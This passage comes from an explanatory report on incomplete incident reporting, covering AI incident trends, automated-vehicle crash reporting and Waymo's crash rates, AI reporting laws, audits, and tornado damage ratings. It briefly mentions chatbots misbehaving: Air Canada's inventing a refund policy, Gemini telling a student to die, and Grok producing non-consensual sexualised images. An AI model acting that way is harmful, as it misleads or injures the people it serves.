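The result also depends heavily on the usage measure. Business spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio of AIID incidents to spending fell by 91 per cent. But most incidents in the index involve consumers, and business spending is a poor measure of their exposure. The only comparison within one company sets OpenAI's moderation actions and reports against ChatGPT messages. Between 2024 and 2025, the actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent. Better detection may have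 hidden a larger improvement, but this comparison comes closest to measuring incidents and use in the same population, and it shows by far the smallest fall.

Even if incidents per unit of use really fell by 80 per cent, harm per use could have risen, because the average incident could have become more than five times as costly. The paper cites signs that the largest losses are growing, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, some of which could settle for tens of millions of dollars.

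## How much does compulsory reporting help?

If companies had to report every harmful event, the reporting probability would be close to 100 per cent. Crash reporting for automated vehicles in the United States comes closest to this. The law has nearly solved the problem of unreported robotaxi crashes, but analysts still need to know how far the vehicles drove and what to compare them with.

### What companies must report about automated vehicles

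The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names, which number 106 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under at least some conditions. Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

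Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was engaged during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Yes | Yes | Five days |
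| A vehicle needs towing | Yes | No | Five days |
| Property damage only | Sometimes | No | 15th of the next month |

A company that fails to report a crash can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The duty to report applies even if the company knows of the crash only from a news story or an unverified complaint.

Companies can't report crashes they don't know about. A robotaxi has many sensors and usually records a crash in detail. Cars with Level 2 systems mostly belong to private owners, and some send the manufacturer so little data that it may hear about a crash only if the owner complains and mentions the system. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. The reporting probability is therefore likely close to 100 per cent for robotaxis, but it could be much lower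 for Level 2 cars and vary widely between manufacturers.

### What a new threshold does to a trend

Until June 2025, companies had to report any automated-vehicle crash that damaged property, however slightly. The third amendment set a $1,000 threshold for crashes with no more serious result. Below that, a company has to report the crash only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, nobody has to report it.

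Crashes like this used to make up much of the record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 736 automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In half of them (368), the automated vehicle had stopped and the crash was probably too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

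Suppose the new threshold halves the share of crashes that are reported, while a company doubles its mileage and its cars crash as often per mile as before. The number of reports stays the same, so anyone who divided it by mileage would conclude that the crash rate had halved.

The amendment also reduced duplicate reports. If two companies know about the same crash, usually only one now has to report it. Teoh and colleagues' initial 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, so this change would probably have reduced the number of records even without the new threshold.

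Analysts can deal with a step change like this by following only the outcomes that companies had to report both before and after it. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) expected its comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments to be unaffected. It stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers, because no human crash record excludes minor crashes based on who hit whom. Following only consistently reported outcomes is similar to tracking only strong tornadoes, except that an airbag deployment is much easier to establish than a tornado's strength. Applying the new threshold to older reports would be harder, because many describe the damage only vaguely.

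### Waymo's crash rate

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage, but Waymo publishes its own. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

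| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the table are approximations from Waymo's crash counts (about 183, 80 and 3). Waymo plots its own intervals on charts. The approximations treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance variation in the counts but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

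### Crashes that nobody reported to the police

The human benchmark comes from police records, and drivers don't report every crash. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and adjusts the human rate accordingly:

adjusted rate = police-recorded rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

The adjusted rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the police-recorded rate must have been about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction would be 1 − 0.67 / 2.56, or 74 per cent instead of 82. In Los Angeles, where the reduction is smaller, it would fall from 65 to 49 per cent. The adjustment considerably increases Waymo's estimated advantage but doesn't account for all of it.

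The 32 per cent comes from police and insurance data and a national phone survey. Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities and that the estimate has no straightforward margin of error. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. If drivers fail to report some of those crashes too, the true reductions are larger than the table shows.

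Underreporting of minor crashes is much harder to correct for. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another. Correcting for underreporting would mean multiplying the number of crashes in police reports by 2.5 using the first figure, or by 3.3 using the second.

Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach, leaving the human figures unchanged and removing the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. For each crash, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, they judged 25 reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 too minor. They counted the 64 crashes in the first two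 groups, which happened over about 50 million miles.

The result depends heavily on which crashes count. The table compares three choices with the human rate of 4.06 police-recorded crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| The 64 reportable or possibly reportable | 1.28 | 68% lower |
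| The 25 clearly reportable | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Only the middle row is Teoh and colleagues' result, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 60 to 75 per cent lower. The first row compares all the crashes Waymo had to report, including minor ones, with only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Someone who downloaded the federal data and divided the crash counts by mileage could easily make that mistake.

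The data on police involvement don't show that the method used by Teoh and colleagues errs against Waymo. They consider it conservative partly because the police were involved in only 68 per cent of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable, but the police were also involved in 16 per cent of the much larger number they had judged too minor. Together, their percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted as reportable or possibly reportable. Police involvement is an imperfect measure, though, because it doesn't always lead to a crash report and people may be quicker to call the police about a robotaxi.

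Police records also differ between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco figure. The human data support this, since 53 per cent of police-recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. San Francisco's records probably omit many minor crashes, which makes its human drivers look safer than they are.

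This evidence is like a shortage of weak tornadoes. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 compared with California's $1,000, may account for some of the difference. For injury crashes alone, where the threshold matters less, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Empty cars make Waymo's injury record look better. Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the Waymo cars in reportable driverless crashes had nobody inside. A known or possible injury occurred in 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty car, compared with 15 of the 33 with an occupied one. If crashes with an empty car had involved such injuries as often as those with an occupied one, Waymo's reduction in crashes with a known or possible injury would have been about 66 per cent instead of 75.

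Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

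Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same problem in federal reports from all the robotaxi companies. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, closing about 42 per cent of the gap.

Tows are also a misleading measure of severity, because companies tow any automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Damage alone would not produce this pattern, since automated vehicles are more often the stationary car that someone else hits.

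Companies also write the crash descriptions, which affects how serious a crash appears and who seems to have caused it. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but a language model given the companies' descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. In another 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, but the model classified 240 of these as too minor to report to the police, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues relied on similar descriptions, so they may have missed some of Waymo's reportable crashes, though they counted every crash with an airbag deployment.

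Another criticism is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads. Teoh and colleagues accept that, but they don't think a rate below the human average is enough to make a robotaxi "safe".

The results also apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make mileage reports compulsory. NHTSA declined in May 2026, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between watching for incidents and comparing risks. NHTSA does plan to make the order, which otherwise expires in 2028, a permanent regulation. The agency expects companies to have to report about 5,400 automated-vehicle crashes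 a year, so researchers will soon be unable to read every description.

### Reporting laws for other kinds of AI

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report some other AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duties elsewhere as of May 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Start date | Will the public see the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
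| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring | August 2026, but see below | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 | Only anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
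| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027. That would also delay the practical effect of Article 73, because a company can't report incidents involving high-risk systems until the rules defining them apply.

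The EU law covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. So it could apply to the credit model that penalises certain postcodes, if someone notices the discrimination. The two American laws are much narrower. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they would apply to almost nothing in the AIID.

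Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, worked through ten real and hypothetical incidents to find out what such rules miss. They identified three gaps that would affect the counts:

- **High thresholds.** California counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does property damage of over $1 billion. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both limits.
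- **Harm that developers can't see.** If someone steals a model, California's duty to report depends on whether the theft has caused harm. The developer may know about the theft but have no way of finding out what the thief did.
- **Many small harms.** The laws assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and no single image would count as a severe incident.

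EU rules for banks deal with the last problem by making them combine computer failures that have the same cause. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, and monitoring continuing harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, for abnormal changes in their rate. That would be more useful for analysing trends than a list of separate emergencies. But unless the authorities publish their figures, outsiders won't be able to use them to correct the public counts.

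### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how much these disclosures reveal about AI harm. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, removed duplicates, and had a language model match the incidents to companies' filings. For 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, a company involved had suitable filings from before and after the incident.

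In half of these cases, the filings never mentioned the type of risk involved. They mentioned it for 67 per cent of system failures, such as security flaws and false chatbot answers, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings warned of the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent.

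Even a match usually means only that the company had published a general warning. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. Another 6,771 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. The study started from public databases, so it can't show whether the filings reveal incidents that journalists missed.

The filings are also a poor guide to trends. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in them fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, because companies added broader warnings about AI after the release of ChatGPT. They still rarely mentioned specific incidents. A count of these warnings would rise steeply, largely because companies changed what they chose to disclose.

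### Measuring the missing share with an audit

An audit can measure the reporting probability directly. Researchers take a random sample of cases, look for harm in every one, and check what share of the harmful events someone had reported.

In 2011, David Classen and colleagues published a review of 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Reviewers searched each record for warning signs, such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote, and doctors confirmed whether medical care had harmed the patient. This method found 354 adverse events. An automated check of the hospitals' administrative data found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4.

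The three methods together found 393 events, of which staff had reported 4, or about 1 per cent. Because so few events were reported, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 per cent, allowing for chance alone. It could be lower still if some harm never appeared in the patients' records. Even at the upper figure, staff reported fewer than one event in 30, although they worked where the harm occurred and had a system for reporting it.

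The AI equivalent would be an audit of a company's logs by people with no stake in the result. Auditors could use software to flag suspicious conversations, then read random samples of both the flagged and unflagged ones. This would be more efficient than reading a purely random sample, because most conversations are harmless. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million conversations and the software flags 10,000.

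| | Conversations | Number read | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,990,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 999 |

The estimated total is about 3,000. If the company's incident record contains 150 of these conversations, the reporting probability is 5 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, because 2 cases in 20,000 are compatible with anything from about 120 to 3,600 cases among all the unflagged conversations. With this source of uncertainty alone, the reporting probability could be between 2.7 and 7.1 per cent.

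If the audit skipped the unflagged conversations, it would miss a third of the harm. Even if a random sample of *n* unflagged conversations contained no harmful ones, the upper 95 per cent limit on the harmful share would be about 3/*n*, which here would still allow about 1,500 harmful conversations.

Logs may show that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, but not whether the person followed it. Auditors would therefore have to contact consenting users or count dangerous responses instead of injuries. For credit decisions, auditors could reassess a random sample of rejected applications and check whether anyone wrongly refused had complained.

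Repeating the audit each year with the same definitions would also help in estimating trends, because analysts would not have to assume that reporting had stayed constant or guess from search interest how much it had changed. Suppose the number of recorded incidents doubles while audits show that the reporting probability has risen from 4 to 6 per cent. Actual incidents have then increased by about a third (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33).

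## How is a tornado's strength rated from its damage?

Even a perfect count gives a minor event the same weight as a disaster, so analysts also want to know how severe each event was. Meteorologists have rated tornadoes' strength since the 1970s, nearly always by inferring the wind speed from the damage instead of measuring it. Edwards, LaDue and colleagues (2013), in *Tornado Intensity Estimation*, found only 31 cases between 1894 and 2011 in which an instrument had recorded a tornado passing directly over it. Tornadoes cross about 1,000 square kilometres of American land a year, roughly 0.01 per cent of the total, so they seldom hit a weather station. Surveyors changed their method in 2007 and later applied the new one more strictly, and both changes altered the record in ways that look like changes in the weather.

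### Fujita's original scale

Ted Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, published the F scale in 1971. According to Lyza, Brooks and Krocak (2025), in *Where Have the EF5s Gone?*, he began with wind speeds and added the damage afterwards. He divided the range between hurricane-force wind and the speed of sound into 12 steps, using the formula

wind speed in metres per second = 6.302 × (F + 2)^1.5

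This puts the start of F1 at 33 metres per second (73 mph) and the start of F5 at 117 (261 mph). Fujita stopped at F5 because he thought nobody could distinguish its damage from that of faster winds. He added F0 for winds below F1 and described the damage he expected in each class. For example, he expected F5 winds to lift whole frame houses off their foundations.

In practice, surveyors matched the damage to the descriptions and read the wind speed off the scale, so any error in Fujita's expectations became an error in the estimated speed. Engineers soon argued that houses fail at much lower speeds than he had assumed. After an F5 tornado hit Moore, Oklahoma, in 1999, one engineering survey concluded that the buildings had probably failed in winds of F2 strength.

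The scale also made little allowance for how well houses were built. In 2002, surveyors rated a tornado in La Plata, Maryland, as F4 and then raised it to F5. They returned it to F4 after an engineer found serious flaws in the buildings whose damage had led to the higher rating, including many houses that were barely attached to their foundations or not attached at all.

The oldest ratings are even less reliable. The National Weather Service adopted the scale during the 1970s, and students rated most of the tornadoes since 1950 from newspaper stories and photographs. Thomas Grazulis, who compiled a history of American tornadoes, suggested that more than 2,000 of those rated F2 between 1954 and 1975 should have been F1.

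### The Enhanced Fujita scale

*A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF-Scale)* (Texas Tech University Wind Science and Engineering Center, 2006) describes the method that replaced Fujita's in February 2007. It lists 28 types of object, called damage indicators, whose damage surveyors use to infer wind speed. These include barns, mobile homes, schools, high-rise buildings and two groups of trees. Each indicator has its own list of degrees of damage, from the first visible damage to total destruction.

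Each degree of damage has three wind speeds: the expected speed for normal construction, and lower and upper bounds for objects that are unusually weak or strong. The Texas Tech team lacked the resources to calculate the speeds from structural models, so it asked six experts in meteorology, engineering and architecture to estimate them. The experts saw one another's estimates and revised their own over three rounds, and the team averaged the results. The speeds are therefore informed opinions and have not been tested directly against measured tornado winds.

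The team also wanted old ratings to remain comparable with new ones. It asked six Weather Service staff to give an F rating to every degree of damage on the new list, and fitted a line to the two sets of speeds:

EF wind speed = 0.6246 × F wind speed + 36.393 (both in mph)

The original F5 class began at a three-second gust of 262 mph, which the formula converts to 200 mph. After some rounding, the classes were as follows.

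| Class | Fujita scale, three-second gust (mph) | EF scale, three-second gust (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45–78 | 65–85 |
| 1 | 79–117 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 118–161 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 162–209 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 210–261 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 262–317 | Over 200 |

An F3 tornado from 1990 was supposed to be equivalent to an EF3 tornado from 2010; only the wind speed assigned to the rating had changed.

### Rating one tornado

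Suppose a tornado tears off most of a house's roof but leaves the walls standing. The surveyor chooses the indicator for one- and two-family homes, then picks the description that best matches the damage, which is the sixth of ten degrees. The expected wind speed for that degree is 122 mph, with bounds of 104 and 142.

Next, the surveyor looks at how the roof was attached. If the construction was ordinary, the estimate stays at 122 mph, which is EF2. Rotten wood, or two nails where there should have been three, would suggest a speed between 104 and 122 mph. Metal hurricane clips would suggest one between 122 and 142 mph. Houses that look equally damaged can therefore be rated EF1, EF2 or EF3.

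| Damage to a house | Expected speed (mph) | Bounds (mph) | Rating if normally built | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof deck lifts, over 20% of roof covering lost | 97 | 81–116 | EF1 | EF0–EF2 |
| Large sections of roof gone, most walls standing | 122 | 104–142 | EF2 | EF1–EF3 |
| Most walls down, except around small inner rooms | 152 | 127–178 | EF3 | EF2–EF4 |
| All walls down | 170 | 142–198 | EF4 | EF3–EF4 |
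| Well-built house destroyed, foundation swept clean | 200 | 165–220 | EF4 | EF3–EF5 |

The surveyor repeats this for other objects along the path. The tornado gets the highest of these ratings, provided the damage immediately around the highest-rated object supports it. If one house has lost all its walls while the fences and trees beside it are intact, the house was probably weak.

These decisions can be hard. In 2001, a tornado destroyed a mobile home near Fulton, Missouri, and killed someone there. Such destruction normally implies winds of about 127 mph, or EF2, with bounds from EF1 to EF3. But the surrounding trees and a satellite dish next to the home were undamaged. Edwards, LaDue and colleagues point out that the wind might have been as weak as EF0, or that a small, intense vortex might have hit only the home. They conclude that the scene could support any of four ratings.

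### Tornadoes with nothing to rate

Some tornadoes cross only grassland, and others leave damage that surveyors can't reach. Surveyors used to rate them 0 by default, which put possibly violent tornadoes in the weakest class for lack of evidence. The Weather Service has since added a rating of EFU, for "unknown", which surveyors began using in 2016.

A 2021 study by Edwards and colleagues left out 111 EFU tornadoes from 2016 to 2018. If surveyors had rated them all EF0, that class would have been about 6 per cent larger. A researcher counting weak tornadoes could mistake their absence for a small decline in number. Adding them to the count wouldn't fully correct the error, because some of them may have been strong.

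### Why a rating is often a floor

A destroyed object shows only that the wind was at least strong enough to destroy it. Surveyors can assign a wind speed of at most 131 mph to a totally destroyed small barn, so if a 200-mph tornado hits nothing sturdier, they can rate it no higher than EF2. For a single-width mobile home, the limit is 148 mph, or EF3.

Lyza and colleagues found that only 12 of the 28 indicators have any wind speeds in the EF5 range. Only four have an expected speed that high: large shopping malls, buildings of 5 to 20 storeys, taller buildings, and institutional buildings such as hospitals. A violent tornado in farming country is unlikely to hit any of these. This is one reason Potvin and colleagues estimate that the record contains only a third of the tornadoes capable of F2+ damage.

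Towns can also lack buildings strong enough to reveal a tornado's full strength. Surveyors rated the tornado that destroyed much of Mayfield, Kentucky, in December 2021 just below EF5. The Weather Network's *The frightening reason violent EF-5 tornadoes are so rare* quotes the engineer Tim Marshall, who thought the rating might have been higher if the tornado had hit more wind-resistant buildings.

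A rating can also be too high if the surveyor misses details about the tornado or the buildings. Engineers have suggested that winds of only F3 strength could have caused the F5 damage in Jarrell, Texas, in 1997, because the tornado lasted so long over each house and the houses were poorly attached.

### What radar measured

*Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate* (Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues, 2021) compares damage ratings with winds estimated from truck-mounted radar. Crews drove close to tornadoes on the American Plains between 1995 and 2006 and scanned them repeatedly. The researchers estimated the peak wind in each of 120 supercell tornadoes. They also checked two subsets with better data, one of tornadoes captured in fine detail and one of tornadoes scanned close to the ground.

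| | All 120, below 500 m | 40 seen in most detail | 28 measured below 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median peak wind | 128 mph | 132 mph | 143 mph |
| Share with EF4 or EF5 winds | 21% | 20% | 25% |

In the official ratings, by contrast, surveyors had put only 1 per cent of all tornadoes from the same states and months in the top two classes.

This contrast exaggerates the error, because the crews had looked for the most promising storms. Wurman and colleagues therefore matched 82 of their tornadoes to the official ratings. Surveyors had rated 7 per cent of the 82 as F4 or F5. That share confirms that the sample was unusually strong, but it is still far below the radar figure. The official rating was 1.5 classes too low on average, at least one class too low for 77 per cent of the tornadoes, and at least three classes too low for 23 per cent. The radar implied a lower class than the official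 one in only 6 per cent of cases.

A small tornado in rural Nebraska in May 2004 had winds of 183 mph, which is EF4 strength, but was officially rated 0, possibly by default. To reduce the effect of such defaults, the researchers repeated the comparison with only the 45 tornadoes rated 1 or higher. The average gap was then 1.2 classes, or about 43 mph. This smaller figure may be too low, because leaving out the zeros also removes tornadoes that surveyors examined and badly underrated.

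### How far the radar results apply

The crews sampled supercell tornadoes, so the finding that over 20 per cent of tornadoes are capable of EF4 or EF5 damage does not cover those from squall lines or hurricanes, which are harder to intercept. The Plains have few buildings, so Wurman and colleagues expect less underrating in the Southeast, where a tornado is more likely to hit something that surveyors can rate.

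Radar winds are also difficult to compare with winds inferred from damage. The radar usually measured the wind more than 60 metres above the ground, well above most houses. It could detect gusts shorter than a second, which might not last long enough to break a building, while the EF scale uses three-second gusts. A Doppler radar measures only movement towards or away from it, so the researchers had to estimate the rest of the wind.

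These problems probably don't explain most of the gap. Wurman and colleagues cite evidence that the wind changes little, or weakens slightly, with height above the lowest 5 to 10 metres. When they removed their adjustments for the unseen part of the wind and for limited radar detail, 13 per cent of the 120 tornadoes still had EF4 or EF5 winds. The crews may also have missed a tornado's strongest moment, which would make the radar figures too low.

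Surveyors had rated all these tornadoes on the original F scale, but Wurman and colleagues sorted the radar winds using EF speeds. The Nebraska tornado's 183 mph is in class 4 on the EF scale but class 3 on the F scale. The official ratings would therefore look less wrong if the researchers had used F-scale speeds.

So part of the gap may come from the wind speeds that experts assigned to each kind of damage, as well as from a shortage of things to damage. A later study, described by Lyza and colleagues, supports this. It found that the EF speeds are probably too low for strong tornadoes, whatever kinds of object they hit. The study used the fixed national radars, which cover the Southeast, but only measurements taken within 500 feet of the ground. Damage occurs in the lowest 30 feet, according to NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?*, so this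 comparison also relies on winds from above the buildings.

The engineers who thought Fujita's speeds were too high could still be right, because a tornado with 200 mph winds may destroy a house that would have collapsed at 150 mph.

### What the new scale did to the record

The switch to the EF scale moved many tornadoes from class 0 to class 1. Edwards and colleagues also found that the number in class 2 rose by 17 per cent, from 1,137 in the last 12 years of the F scale to 1,327 in the first 12 years of the EF scale.

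Recorded widths changed much more. The average path grew from 89 to 151 metres, an increase of about 70 per cent, and most of the change came as soon as surveyors began using the new scale. Paths became wider in every class. The change also affected a common measure of how destructive a tornado could be:

destruction potential = path length × path width × (rating + 1)

Within each class, the average roughly doubled. Edwards and colleagues know of no weather-related reason for the jump, but someone who didn't know about the new scale might conclude that tornadoes had become twice as dangerous in 2007.

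The newer widths may be closer to the truth. Wurman and colleagues used radar and found a median diameter of roughly 250 to 500 metres across the strongest winds, while the official median was under 100 metres, though the official figure measures the width of the damage. More careful surveys could therefore make each entry more accurate while making the series less suitable for measuring a trend.

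### The missing EF5s

The change of scale may also have led surveyors to underrate some tornadoes of the highest class. The United States had no EF5-rated tornado between the one that struck Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013 and one that struck in June 2025, the longest such gap in the record.

Lyza and colleagues estimated how unlikely the gap was. Between 1880 and 2013, at least one tornado had the top rating in 59 of 134 years, or 44 per cent. If every year had the same independent chance, the probability of none in the ten years from 2014 to 2023 would be

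(1 − 0.44)^10 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

That figure overstates how surprising the gap is, because it applies to one decade chosen in advance. Under the same assumptions, the probability of at least one ten-year gap in the 144 years from 1880 to 2023 is about 17 per cent. For the 17 years from 2007 to 2023, when the EF scale was in use, it is about 1 per cent. The 44 per cent is uncertain too, because the ratings before 1950 come from Grazulis's reading of historical documents.

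The rules for houses provide better evidence. On the F scale, a tornado that swept a well-built house from its foundation was rated F5. On the EF scale, the expected wind speed for the same damage is 200 mph, and EF5 starts at 201. The formula linking the two scales started EF5 at exactly 200 mph, but the Texas Tech team rounded the top of each class to a multiple of five, so 200 became the top of EF4. Under a strict reading, a house swept from its foundation now supports an EF5 rating only if its builders exceeded the building code.

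The new threshold can't be the whole explanation, because surveyors rated nine tornadoes EF5 between 2007 and 2013. They interpreted the rules more flexibly then and considered other evidence. In Parkersburg, Iowa, they considered how finely the wind had shredded debris and how deeply it had scoured the ground. In Hackleburg, Alabama, they noted vehicles thrown 150 to 200 yards. Surveyors in Joplin, Missouri, identified 22 houses with EF5 damage, but civil engineers later concluded that none of that damage had required EF5 winds. Other researchers defended the rating because the tornado had moved concrete parking stops anchored with steel bars.

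Lyza and colleagues attribute the gap largely to stricter application of the scale, and the ratings of less extreme tornadoes support this explanation. For most of the F era, about a quarter of the tornadoes that reached one class also reached the next. Edwards and colleagues found that this share began to fall steeply in 2013 and was close to a tenth by 2018. If the same share applies at each step, that drop reduces the fraction of tornadoes in class 1 or above that reach class 4 from about 1 in 64 to about 1 in 1,000. The drop began six years after the scale was replaced in 2007, so an analyst who looked for a change only in that year would have missed it.

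Lyza and colleagues then tried counting EF4 tornadoes with estimated winds of 190 to 200 mph as EF5s. This would be equivalent to lowering the threshold from 201 to 190 mph. The share of years since 1880 with at least one top-rated tornado became 44.4 per cent, almost the same as before the gap. (The paper gives 55.6 per cent, which must be the share of years without one.)

The result is less clear-cut for counts of tornadoes than for counts of years. The table shows top-rated tornadoes as a share of all tornadoes in class 1 or above.

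| Period and definition | Top-rated tornadoes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to January 2007, F5 | 28 of 17,375 | 0.16% |
| February 2007 to 2022, official EF5 | 9 of 8,626 | 0.10% |
| February 2007 to 2022, threshold of 190 mph | 23 of 8,626 | 0.27% |
| The same, without the outbreak of 26–28 April 2011 | 14 of 8,434 | 0.17% |

The lower threshold matches the old frequency only without one exceptional outbreak, which had four official EF5s and five more tornadoes in the 190–200 mph range. Lyza and colleagues have a case for excluding this three-day outbreak, because it dominates the total. But they didn't exclude extreme outbreaks from the F era, such as the one in April 1974.

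The evidence is strong that rating practice caused much of the gap, but it doesn't establish that 190 mph is the right threshold. Lyza and colleagues also suggest raising the estimated speeds of the borderline tornadoes above 200 mph, which would have the same effect on the counts and fit the radar evidence better. According to NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?*, the researchers have shared their findings with the group revising the scale.

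### How Enderlin ended the gap

The tornado that ended the gap struck near Enderlin, North Dakota, late on 20 June 2025 and killed three people. Surveyors first rated it EF3. It had swept a farmstead's foundation clean, but the National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) explains that this damage could support only a limited rating because of a lack of proper anchoring.

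The tornado had also derailed 33 cars of a freight train, including loaded grain cars weighing about 130 tonnes each, and thrown an empty tanker car, weighing about 33 tonnes, 145 metres from the track. Rail cars aren't among the 28 damage indicators, although Edwards, LaDue and colleagues had listed them in 2013 as a possible addition. The Weather Service asked engineers to work out how much wind it would take to move them.

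Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025) describes the method. In 2024, the university's Connell Miller and colleagues published a study of how far tornadoes throw large, compact objects, which found that a distance of more than 50 metres generally indicates EF5 winds. The tanker was thrown almost three times that far, but it was heavier than any object in the study, so applying the 50-metre rule to it required extrapolation. The engineers' separate calculations for the rail cars also gave wind speeds well above the EF5 threshold.

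Other evidence supported this. The wind had stripped bark from trees along a nearby river, and the strongest signal on the regional weather radar coincided with the derailment. On 6 October, the Weather Service raised the rating to EF5, with winds of more than 210 mph. Prairie Public's *Enderlin tornado rating upgraded to EF5* (2025) reports that the upgrade followed months of analysis.

If the train had passed earlier, the tornado would have been just as strong, but surveyors could have judged it only by the damage to trees and a poorly anchored farmstead, and they probably wouldn't have rated it EF5. The rating also depended on research that didn't exist when surveyors assessed most of the tornadoes in the gap. If engineers now apply the method widely and EF5 ratings become more common, the increase won't by itself be evidence that tornadoes have become stronger.

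### Keeping the evidence

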